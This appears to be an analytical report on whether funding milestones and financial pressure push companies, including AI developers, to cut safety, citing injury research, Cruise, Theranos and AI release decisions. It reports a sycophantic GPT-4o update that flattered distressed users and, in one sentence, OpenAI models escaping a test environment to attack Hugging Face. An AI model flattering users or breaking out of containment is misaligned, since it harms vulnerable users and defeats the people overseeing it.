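| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut on foreign profits brought home, 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | About −2.4% | Not clearly different from zero in one test that compared workplaces within the same industry |
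| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those of companies with a lot of debt falling due | About +2.8% | Injuries were already following a different trend at these workplaces |
| Doubling of the oil price | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | About −2.2% | Only 150 workplaces, belonging to 19 companies |

Cohn and Wardlaw report larger effects, of 8 to 12 percent, because they scale each result up to a change in cash flow worth about 15 percent of a company's assets. This assumes the effect grows in proportion to the change in cash flow. Still, whether one event affected a company was almost unrelated to whether the others did, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

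An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw note that its sample was small and that it counted violations found by inspectors. A company can cut training or maintenance in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each injury also cost the company $99,000, partly because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. Despite this cost, injuries rose when companies were short of money. This is relevant to premise 5, that reputation, liability and governance do not offset the pressure to cut safety.

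### Injuries near an earnings target

An earnings forecast resembles a usage milestone more than a cash shortage does, because a narrow miss can hurt a company badly. eBay's share price fell 22 percent when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below analysts' forecasts.

The accounting professors Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel give that example in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary of their research on whether such targets affect injuries. They looked for companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, since earlier research had found that these companies often manage their earnings to meet it. Injury rates at these companies were roughly 12 percent higher than at others.

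UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes data from 868 companies, with more than 35,000 annual workplace records from 2002 to 2011. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that just met or beat earnings forecasts and 3.69 at the rest. After Caskey and Ozel adjusted for other factors, the gap ranged from 5 to 15 percent, depending on the test.

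They found signs of two causes. Injuries were higher where companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee was producing more. The spending measure is crude because companies do not report safety spending separately.

The result fits the threshold effect, in which pressure peaks close to a target. But companies were not assigned to the group at random. A surge in orders could lengthen working hours, cause accidents and lift earnings just above the forecast without anyone cutting safety to hit a target. However, a surge should also have pushed some companies far above the forecast, and the comparison group, which included those companies, had a lower injury rate.

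The effect was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raise insurance premiums more, and at companies that depend on government contracts, which they can lose if their safety record is poor. Injuries are harder for managers to ignore in these settings.

Later researchers used the same method to study harm to people outside the company. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Thomas and colleagues found in 2022 that American companies released 15 percent more toxic pollution when they just met or beat forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin. Pollution is closer to the AI case than workplace injuries are, because neighbours, unlike employees, cannot ask for higher pay in return for the risk.

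### More cash and more valuable sales have opposite effects

A funding milestone makes each extra sale more valuable until the company reaches it, and then provides cash. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separates these two effects in American metal mines. When world metal prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially. When mines got more cash but extra production did not become more valuable, injuries fell.

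Suppose a repair stops a mine for an hour and prevents $12,000 of expected injury costs. If an hour's production earns $10,000, the manager has a financial reason to make the repair. If higher prices raise those earnings to $15,000, the manager does better financially by skipping it. A cash windfall leaves the cost of the lost hour at $10,000 and may let a mine make a repair it could not otherwise afford.

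A milestone that the developer hasn't yet reached works like the higher metal price, because every sale also improves the developer's chance of getting the next tranche. Unconditional funding works like the windfall. The injuries caused by a shortage of money are a poor guide for a company with as much cash as Anthropic. The mines that were busy because prices were high are a better guide. Fast-growing demand for AI could have the same effect as those high prices, even without a milestone.

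Safety also seems to depend on who controls the company. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe after companies broke a loan condition and their lenders gained more control, which it attributes to pressure to cut costs. This supports Weiss's argument that funders can use their leverage against safety. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that coal mines became less safe when listed companies owned them, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. The decline was also concentrated where shareholders probably knew much less than managers, and where the previous private owner had stronger local ties.

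But new owners can also make a company safer. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied listed American companies taken over by private equity firms, which buy companies to improve and resell them. Injury rates fell by 11 to 15 percent relative to similar workplaces between the four years before a buyout and the four years after. They fell even though buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which the earlier findings linked to more injuries. Companies that took on more debt improved less, but other changes outweighed the effect of the debt.

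Injury rates fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and whose big shareholders traded often. Cohn and colleagues suggest that leaving the stock market may have freed managers from short-term pressure, but they call this speculative. Companies whose injury rates fell more were also more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for the new owner to sell.

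That last result suggests that a coming sale can encourage safety if buyers can check it. Injury logs and inspection records are easy to compare between companies. An investor in an AI developer can check its revenue, but has no equally reliable measure of how dangerous its models are.

### Recalls, and recalls that wait for a refinancing

Product recalls are evidence about customers' safety. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. To better test whether financial pressure causes recalls, the researchers used two events that suddenly reduced cash flow across an industry. Separately, they found more recalls at companies with more debt falling due when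 the financial crisis began. This last comparison may have the same weakness as Cohn and Wardlaw's, since companies with debt about to fall due can differ from others in many ways.

Financial pressure can also delay the announcement of a recall. Xie (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that vehicle makers delayed large safety recalls to refinance maturing long-term debt first. The regulator did not time its own investigations around those debts, and the companies' reported timelines of events were consistent with deliberate delay.

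Of all this research, Xie's most directly links a funding event to a safety decision. The manufacturer's silence is harmful because people keep driving faulty cars while it negotiates with lenders. An AI developer that discovers a flaw a few weeks before a funding round would have the same reason to delay disclosing it. Quick repairs would limit the harm, and a developer whose model runs online can often repair it without announcing a fault, which a carmaker usually cannot do.

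### Cruise and the $1.35 billion milestone

In May 2018, General Motors (GM), the majority owner of Cruise, announced that SoftBank's Vision Fund would invest $2.25 billion in Cruise for a 19.6 percent stake. According to GM's *SoftBank Vision Fund to Invest $2.25 Billion in GM Cruise* (2018), SoftBank would pay $900 million when the deal closed and $1.35 billion once Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment". Cruise planned to reach that point in 2019 but did not do so until February 2022, according to *Cruise to raise $1.35 billion from SoftBank as it readies robotaxis*.

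Cruise reached the milestone by offering free driverless rides to the public in San Francisco. Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise Begins Offering Driverless Rides* reports that opening the service to people outside the company met SoftBank's requirement. In Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*, Cruise's interim chief executive, Kyle Vogt, described the condition as having "started operating fully driverless cars". Under either description, Cruise did not need many passengers or any revenue. It began with few users and was still waiting for permission to charge fares.

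The milestone therefore gave Cruise a reason to open a service, but not to make it large. It may have encouraged Cruise to start with free rides before it could charge. But Cruise was more than two years behind schedule by then and SoftBank's commitment was still in place, so the milestone can't have set a strict early deadline. GM had also invested $1.1 billion at the start, which made Cruise less dependent on SoftBank.

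SoftBank never paid the second tranche. In March 2022, GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and invested the $1.35 billion itself. GM told the SEC that SoftBank would no longer have "any rights with respect to Cruise" (Fortune, 2022), so any pressure from the milestone ended with the sale.

When the public rides began, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told shareholders in a letter that they brought Cruise closer to "generating $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade" (Fortune, 2022). In June 2022, California regulators let Cruise charge for driverless rides, the first such permission in the state (Liedtke, 2022, *GM’s Cruise can now charge for robotaxi rides in San Francisco*). In August 2023, regulators allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and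 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet there.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers who later reviewed the crash found that the software had misclassified it as a side impact.

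The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to examine its response, reported in January 2024 that employees had shown or tried to show regulators a video of the crash without pointing out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving a false report to federal safety regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the next month.

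Neither the regulators nor Quinn Emanuel traced the crash or Cruise's response to SoftBank's condition. GM's revenue goal is a more plausible source of pressure, since it gave Cruise a reason to run a large service and was still in place in 2023. That is also an inference from the timing, and a company with no growth target could have had a similar software fault.

### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded more slowly. It began as a Google project in 2009, opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and did not open them to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024.

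Waymo publishes its crash record. In research covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer injuring pedestrians, than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo researchers took part in this work, and the comparison relies on an estimate of how many crashes human drivers fail to report. Despite its caution, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

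Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024 after years of losses and gradual growth, so a company can keep its investors without expanding quickly. But ample funding does not necessarily make a developer cautious, because Cruise also had a rich parent and billions of dollars. Waymo had also worked on the technology for longer and used a different design, so comparing the two companies cannot isolate the effect of SoftBank's milestone.

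### Theranos and the Walgreens launch

Theranos, a blood-testing startup, offered patients a product that was not ready. It claimed that its own small analyser could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. The pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed to offer the tests in its stores and provided Theranos with $140 million through a $100 million "innovation fee" and a $40 million loan that could convert into shares.

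Theranos opened its first Walgreens location in September 2013 and later operated in about 40 of the chain's stores, nearly all in Arizona. According to the SEC's 2018 complaint, its analyser never performed more than about 12 of the more than 200 tests Theranos offered. The company ran many of the others on commercial machines it had altered to accept small samples, or sent them to outside laboratories.

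The Walgreens partnership gave Theranos a reason to launch before its analyser was ready, and the launch helped it raise money. The SEC alleged that Theranos obtained more than $700 million from investors by misleading them about its technology, business and finances. Its presence in a national pharmacy chain made those claims more believable. Whatever the Walgreens contract required, this resembles implicit usage-contingent financing, in which visible adoption raises a company's valuation in its next funding round.

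Federal inspectors concluded in January 2016 that practices at Theranos's California laboratory posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients. Theranos later voided two years of results from its own machines, and it voided or corrected about 10 percent of patients' test results in Arizona. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes harms including misdiagnoses and delayed treatment.

A jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients. A second jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, on both sets of charges. Holmes received a sentence of more than 11 years. Walgreens sued Theranos for breach of contract in 2016, and the two companies settled.

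Theranos misled Walgreens too, so Walgreens can't simply have pressed it to launch tests that both companies knew were unready. In Laux's model, disguising a weak project harms only the founder and investors. At Theranos it also harmed patients, because the disguise involved selling them tests. An AI developer that met a launch date set under the same funding pressure, but was honest with investors about its model's faults, would be a different case.

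### Why failures cannot show how often pressure causes harm

Theranos and Cruise are well known because they went wrong. A collection of such cases cannot show how often funding pressure leads to harm, because it leaves out the companies that faced the same pressure and harmed nobody.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 startups have staged funding, the share Bienz and Hirsch found in Germany, and that 1 percent of startups cause serious harm whether or not their funding is staged. Someone who studied all ten harmful startups would find staged funding at seven of them and might blame it, although it had no effect. If staged funding doubled the risk, there would be 14 harmful startups with it and three without, so 82 percent of harmful startups would have staged funding instead of 70 percent. Researchers could not distinguish these two situations by studying a few famous cases. They would also have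 to count the startups that caused no harm.

Among 105,342 American venture-backed companies founded since 2000, Dyck and colleagues found 550, or about 0.5 percent, with fraud cases that courts had not dismissed. Including dismissed cases and allegations in the news raises the number to 907, or 0.9 percent. The true rate must be higher because some fraud goes undiscovered. The detected rate was 7.2 percent among companies that investors valued at $500 million or more in their first venture round, but regulators and lawyers may watch such companies more closely.

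Most of these frauds were not safety failures. Investors were among the victims in 88 percent of the SEC's cases, and the general public in 8 percent. The public was a victim in 22 percent of the Justice Department's criminal cases.

Dyck and colleagues compared newly listed companies that had received venture funding with those that had not. Both groups faced the same disclosure rules and the same lawyers looking for cases. The venture-backed companies were 4.8 percentage points more likely to face a securities class action over conduct within two years of listing, though the gap appeared only after 2012. This is a fairer comparison than a list of scandals, but it covers venture funding in general, not specifically funding paid out as companies reach milestones.

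Their results on control are some evidence against the view that powerful investors are the main danger. Fraud was more likely when founders controlled the board, when investors owned less of the company, and when the startup first raised money in a hot market, with investors competing for deals. This suggests that the sought-after AI founders Goodwin describes, who have lasting control of their boards, need more supervision. However, investors have much less reason to stop a cut in safety testing that raises revenue and endangers strangers than to stop fraud against themselves. Lenders also appear to have made safety worse when they gained control.

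### How far the injury research applies to AI

Employees who get hurt can claim compensation, join a union or leave, all of which cost the employer money. A stranger harmed through misuse of an AI model may never learn which developer was responsible. If companies cut safety even when they pay for much of the resulting harm, they might cut it more when they pay for little of it. The pollution research supports this, although its 15 percent estimate is close to the estimates for injuries.

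Injuries are also common enough for managers to notice. At the average rate in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample, a factory with 350 workers has about 14 injuries a year, so its managers would soon see the results of cutting maintenance. But an AI developer could shorten its tests for dangerous capabilities several times without any visible consequence and conclude that the tests were unnecessary. An effect of a few percent on everyday injuries is therefore weak evidence of the size of the effect on rare disasters.

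The pressures also differ. A company has to repay debt but not money from selling shares. Cutting costs directly helps it meet an earnings target but not a revenue target. The mining research comes closest to studying the pressure of a revenue target, because it examines what happens when extra output becomes more valuable. But a mine can raise output within days by working longer hours, while an AI developer short of computing power may be unable to serve more customers however hard its staff work.

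Most of the companies in the injury studies were also older than the leading AI developers. *Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?* found little overall relationship between a company's age and its injury risk, and newer companies appeared less likely to have injuries serious enough to cause a missed day of work. But among companies that had reported at least one injury in 2000, risk in later years fell with age. This could mean that new companies underreport injuries, even though American law requires many employers to log them. There is no comparable national log of harm from AI models.

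## What AI developers have done around funding rounds

OpenAI and Anthropic have hurried some releases and held back others, and neither kind of decision shows a clear link to their funding. OpenAI squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week in 2024, almost five months before its next funding round. Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general sale in April 2026, the same month Amazon and Google promised it large sums, subject to conditions. There is good evidence that launch dates and usage figures have influenced safety decisions at OpenAI, but none that funding terms set those dates or figures.

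| Date | Release or safety decision | Nearest large funding event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o after a week of tests for catastrophic risks | $6.6 billion round, October 2024 |
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its safety documentation | None, since Google pays for its own models |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases a flattering GPT-4o update and withdraws it within days | $40 billion agreement with SoftBank, end of March 2025 |
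| October 2025 | OpenAI aims for 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year | SoftBank's restructuring deadline, end of 2025 |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Amazon and Google agreements, 20 and 24 April 2026 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards | $65 billion round, May 2026 |
| July to September 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and delays its Astra model | Amazon's last conditional payment, July 2026 |
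| 6 October 2026 | Anthropic widens access to its models' hacking abilities for vetted professionals | S-1 filing, 26 October 2026 |

Funding events are so frequent at these companies that almost any decision falls near one. Anthropic announced investments, filed its S-1 or sold shares in February, April, May, October and November 2026. The remaining months through November, except July and August, were each next to one of these. Even if Anthropic had chosen its release dates at random, most would have seemed timed to a funding event.

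### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. The company's leaders set a launch date in May 2024. According to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the framework's tests began, and testers squeezed the tests into a single week despite employees' complaints. "We basically failed at the process," one person familiar with the matter said.

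A member of the preparedness team disagreed. He accepted that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed beforehand and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in different cities. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A bad result would therefore not have delayed the launch. The plan protected users only from flaws that testers could find in a week.

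Some testing lasted much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers who worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, from about two months before the launch to more than a month after it. OpenAI held back some audio and video features at first, so the later testing may have concerned features that were not yet public.

None of these accounts mentions investors. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition is a simpler explanation for the date than fundraising. A successful launch could still have helped OpenAI raise money in October, but launching a few weeks later would have helped almost as much.

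OpenAI promised to allow more time for safety testing in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had cut the time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some evaluators got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Even if OpenAI launched twelve models a year and tested each for a week, the total would be less than half the time GPT-4 received.

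Automated tests can do in an hour what once took a person days, so less testing time does not necessarily mean less thorough testing. But one of OpenAI's own testers called the change "reckless", which suggests that automation had not made up for the lost time. City AM attributed the change to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI had also just agreed to the $40 billion investment from SoftBank, but the published condition on that money was a corporate restructuring, which a faster launch would not have helped to complete.

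### The update that users preferred

Later in April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that was too *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or distressed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company approved the update.

During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update's results on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check their impression. It decided to trust the users' response and later said this was "the wrong call".

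*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, describes the same decision, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the trial were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too eager to keep conversations going. Anthropic had created a test for sycophancy in 2022.

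OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, after users complained publicly. It went back to its March version to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding, although Altman considered it too sycophantic as well. In August, OpenAI replaced it as the default with GPT-5, which outside experts found safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

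The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is the best evidence that an AI developer can put a usage measure ahead of a safety concern. The measure rose because people returned more often to a chatbot that flattered them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The evidence that investors caused this is much weaker. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI was under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and the billions it needed from investors, but they quote nobody who said the pressure affected the approval. Any company that sells subscriptions wants its users to return, even if it needs no more capital.

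The withdrawal is also evidence that, contrary to premise 5, reputation sometimes offsets the pressure. OpenAI gave up a version that trial users had preferred and promised to treat flaws in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. But it acted within days because its users could see the flattery. The mental health crises were less visible, partly because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

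### Usage targets inside OpenAI

GPT-5 was less flattering, and some users disliked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". A linked memo included the goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

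Turley's message supports premise 4, that safety work can lower usage. OpenAI's response was mixed. Altman announced that month that OpenAI would let users choose a friendlier personality and let adults have erotic conversations. The company also updated the model in October to recognise users in distress more reliably, and did not bring back the old model as the default.

Competition explains the alarm well. *OpenAI CEO declares "code red"* reports that Google's Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Muppidi, Drew and colleagues describe the "code red", a further appeal by Altman to OpenAI's staff, as an attempt to get bigger improvements to ChatGPT.

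OpenAI missed its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and several monthly sales targets in early 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Missing the user goal may have lowered the price of its February round, but investors still committed $110 billion.

Shortly before that round, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 percent a month and that an updated chat model would come out that week, according to The Decoder. At 10 percent a month, ChatGPT would have grown from the 800 million weekly users OpenAI last reported in January to more than one billion in April. It was still short of one billion in late July, so growth must have slowed. OpenAI may have timed the new model to attract investors, but it releases models every few weeks, so the timing could also be a coincidence.

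### Anthropic limits Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company instead gave the model, for defensive use only, to a group of large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free usage, slightly more than a day's revenue at its annual run-rate of $30 billion.

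Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the restriction did not come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic had also, for the first time, introduced a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use an early version widely.

Anthropic announced the restriction on Mythos Preview 13 days before its agreement with Amazon and 17 days before its agreement with Google. This suggests that conditional funding doesn't always make a developer maximise its sales, because Anthropic kept its best product off the market while it was presumably negotiating these deals. The example is weaker because Google knew about the restriction when it signed, so Google and Anthropic could have set revenue targets that Anthropic could reach without selling Mythos Preview widely.

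Anthropic may also have given up little by restricting the model. On 20 April, it said that growth was straining its infrastructure and had made Claude less reliable at peak hours. Selling a new model to everyone might just have taken processors away from existing customers. The limited release also won the company publicity and gave several of its funders early access. On the same day as the release, Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in *Claude Mythos Preview* that Google would offer the model to selected cloud customers.

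Anthropic's conduct after signing is more informative. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It had a revenue target to meet by then and was preparing for a listing, which The Decoder had predicted within months in *Google pours up to $40 billion into ChatGPT rival Anthropic*. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and only restricted users received a version without this safeguard. Anthropic gained a product it could sell to everyone while still limiting the most dangerous uses.

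Anthropic released the public model two months after the restricted one. In April, it had said that it wanted to sell models like the restricted one widely once its safeguards were good enough, and that it would try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. The safeguards may have been ready by June, or the revenue target may have led Anthropic to accept them sooner than it otherwise would have. Only a record of what its testers advised could show which explanation is right.

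In October, 20 days before the S-1 appeared, Anthropic loosened some limits by expanding its programme for security professionals, which offers them advanced hacking capabilities and filters that block fewer requests. But the company had promised in April, before it had agreed any revenue target with Google, to let such professionals apply for exemptions.

### OpenAI slows down

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later deactivated one unreleased model that played a key role, according to Fortune (2026).

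OpenAI then accepted some expensive delays. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its system for monitoring what models do during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. At that rate, a fixed number of processors can do about 17 percent less of that work.

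On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model with this ability can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

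OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said that the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for the previous model. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking features. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it released Astra within days of the announcement.

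As PYMNTS reported, Amazon had finished paying its conditional $35 billion by 31 July, so no large payment from Amazon was at stake when OpenAI announced the delay to Astra. OpenAI might or might not have been less cautious in May. The episode is better evidence about the implicit form of usage-contingent financing, because OpenAI was still preparing to list and slowed its next major model anyway. However, a serious public accident had just given it strong reasons to do so, and investors might have worried more about another accident than about a few weeks' delay.

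### Reorganised safety teams

OpenAI reorganised its safety work in the same summer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its experts on each risk now reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks.

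The Next Web links the change to OpenAI's preparations to go public, because the company described the change as streamlining and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests". No one appears to have lost their job, and experts who sit with the engineers may catch problems earlier. But a separate team can object to a launch more easily than people who report to the managers in charge of that launch.

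OpenAI had already closed three other teams concerned with the long-term risks of AI. The Next Web dates these closures to May 2024, October 2024 and February 2026. The last two happened in the same months as funding rounds. However, the leader of the team closed in October 2024 had just resigned, as had both leaders of Superalignment, the team closed in May 2024. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20 percent of the company's computing power when it announced the team in 2023.

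OpenAI merged its safety and research departments shortly before the reported break-up. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that demands on safety were increasing and that "release cycles have come down greatly". Shorter cycles mean less testing of each model unless the safety staff grow or work faster.

### Policies that depend on competitors

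Both companies' safety policies take competition into account. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI's April 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revised framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

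The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. One of Anthropic's reasons is that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones could take the lead.

Neither clause depends on funding, so a missed revenue target would not allow OpenAI, for example, to weaken its safeguards. But if a competitor had already released a dangerous model, OpenAI's managers would have to judge whether an adjustment was safe, and a large payment that depended on growth would give them a reason to decide that it was. The policies are minimum standards, and Anthropic went beyond its own when it restricted Mythos Preview.

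### What departing staff blamed

Several former OpenAI and Anthropic employees have criticised the pace of releases. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date.

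David Robinson announced in October 2026 that he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not taking enough care, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it had done so that summer.

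Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after four months. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his view that Anthropic and OpenAI care more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to "cut corners" later. Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for controlling AI much more capable than people (The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

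Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that Coxon left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares. He therefore no longer gained from a higher Anthropic valuation, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Colleagues who stayed did gain, so the share price could influence them even if no investor asked for anything.

In these published remarks, the critics blame competition, launch schedules or company culture, and none mentions a funding milestone. This is some evidence that milestones matter less than competition. This evidence would be stronger if safety researchers normally saw investment contracts, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep the important terms secret and may not share them with most employees.

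### Google as a comparison

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, competes with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not need to sell shares to outside investors to pay for its next model. If outside funding were the main cause of rushed releases, Google should release its models more cautiously than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Google's history suggests that competition alone can speed up a release. Google announced a chatbot model called LaMDA in 2021 but opened it only to limited groups of testers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, less than four months later. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work throughout.

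Google has also released a model before publishing its safety documentation. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety, but its critics could not check that testing at the time.

Like the other two companies, Google sometimes accepts lower usage. In February 2024, it stopped Gemini from generating images of people after Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, and it did not begin restoring the feature until August. The fault was embarrassing and easy to see, as was ChatGPT's flattery a year later.

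The comparison between Google and OpenAI is useful but far from perfect. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly listed, so its managers must also consider investors' reactions. Google earns most of its money from products other than chatbots, and it has more to lose if a chatbot damages its reputation. It could therefore be more cautious than OpenAI for reasons unrelated to how either company raises capital.

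### Separating funding from other pressures

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats several causes of inadequate care at AI developers separately. Trout (2025) distinguishes a race for market share, companies' inability to pay for all the harm they might cause, and overconfident founders, among others. These can all operate at a company that has no funding milestone. They would also affect releases at different times:

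| Cause | When it should affect a release | Episode that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Funding milestone | Shortly before a deadline, until the investor pays | None known |
| Next round or listing | In the months before a share sale | Possibly OpenAI's new model in February 2026 |
| Competition | Around a competitor's launch or growth | GPT-4o in 2024, Bard in 2023 |
| Customer demand | When processors become available | Possibly the limits on Mythos Preview |
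| Government requests | After officials intervene | None established here |
| Leaders' beliefs | When they learn of a new danger | Mythos Preview, Astra |

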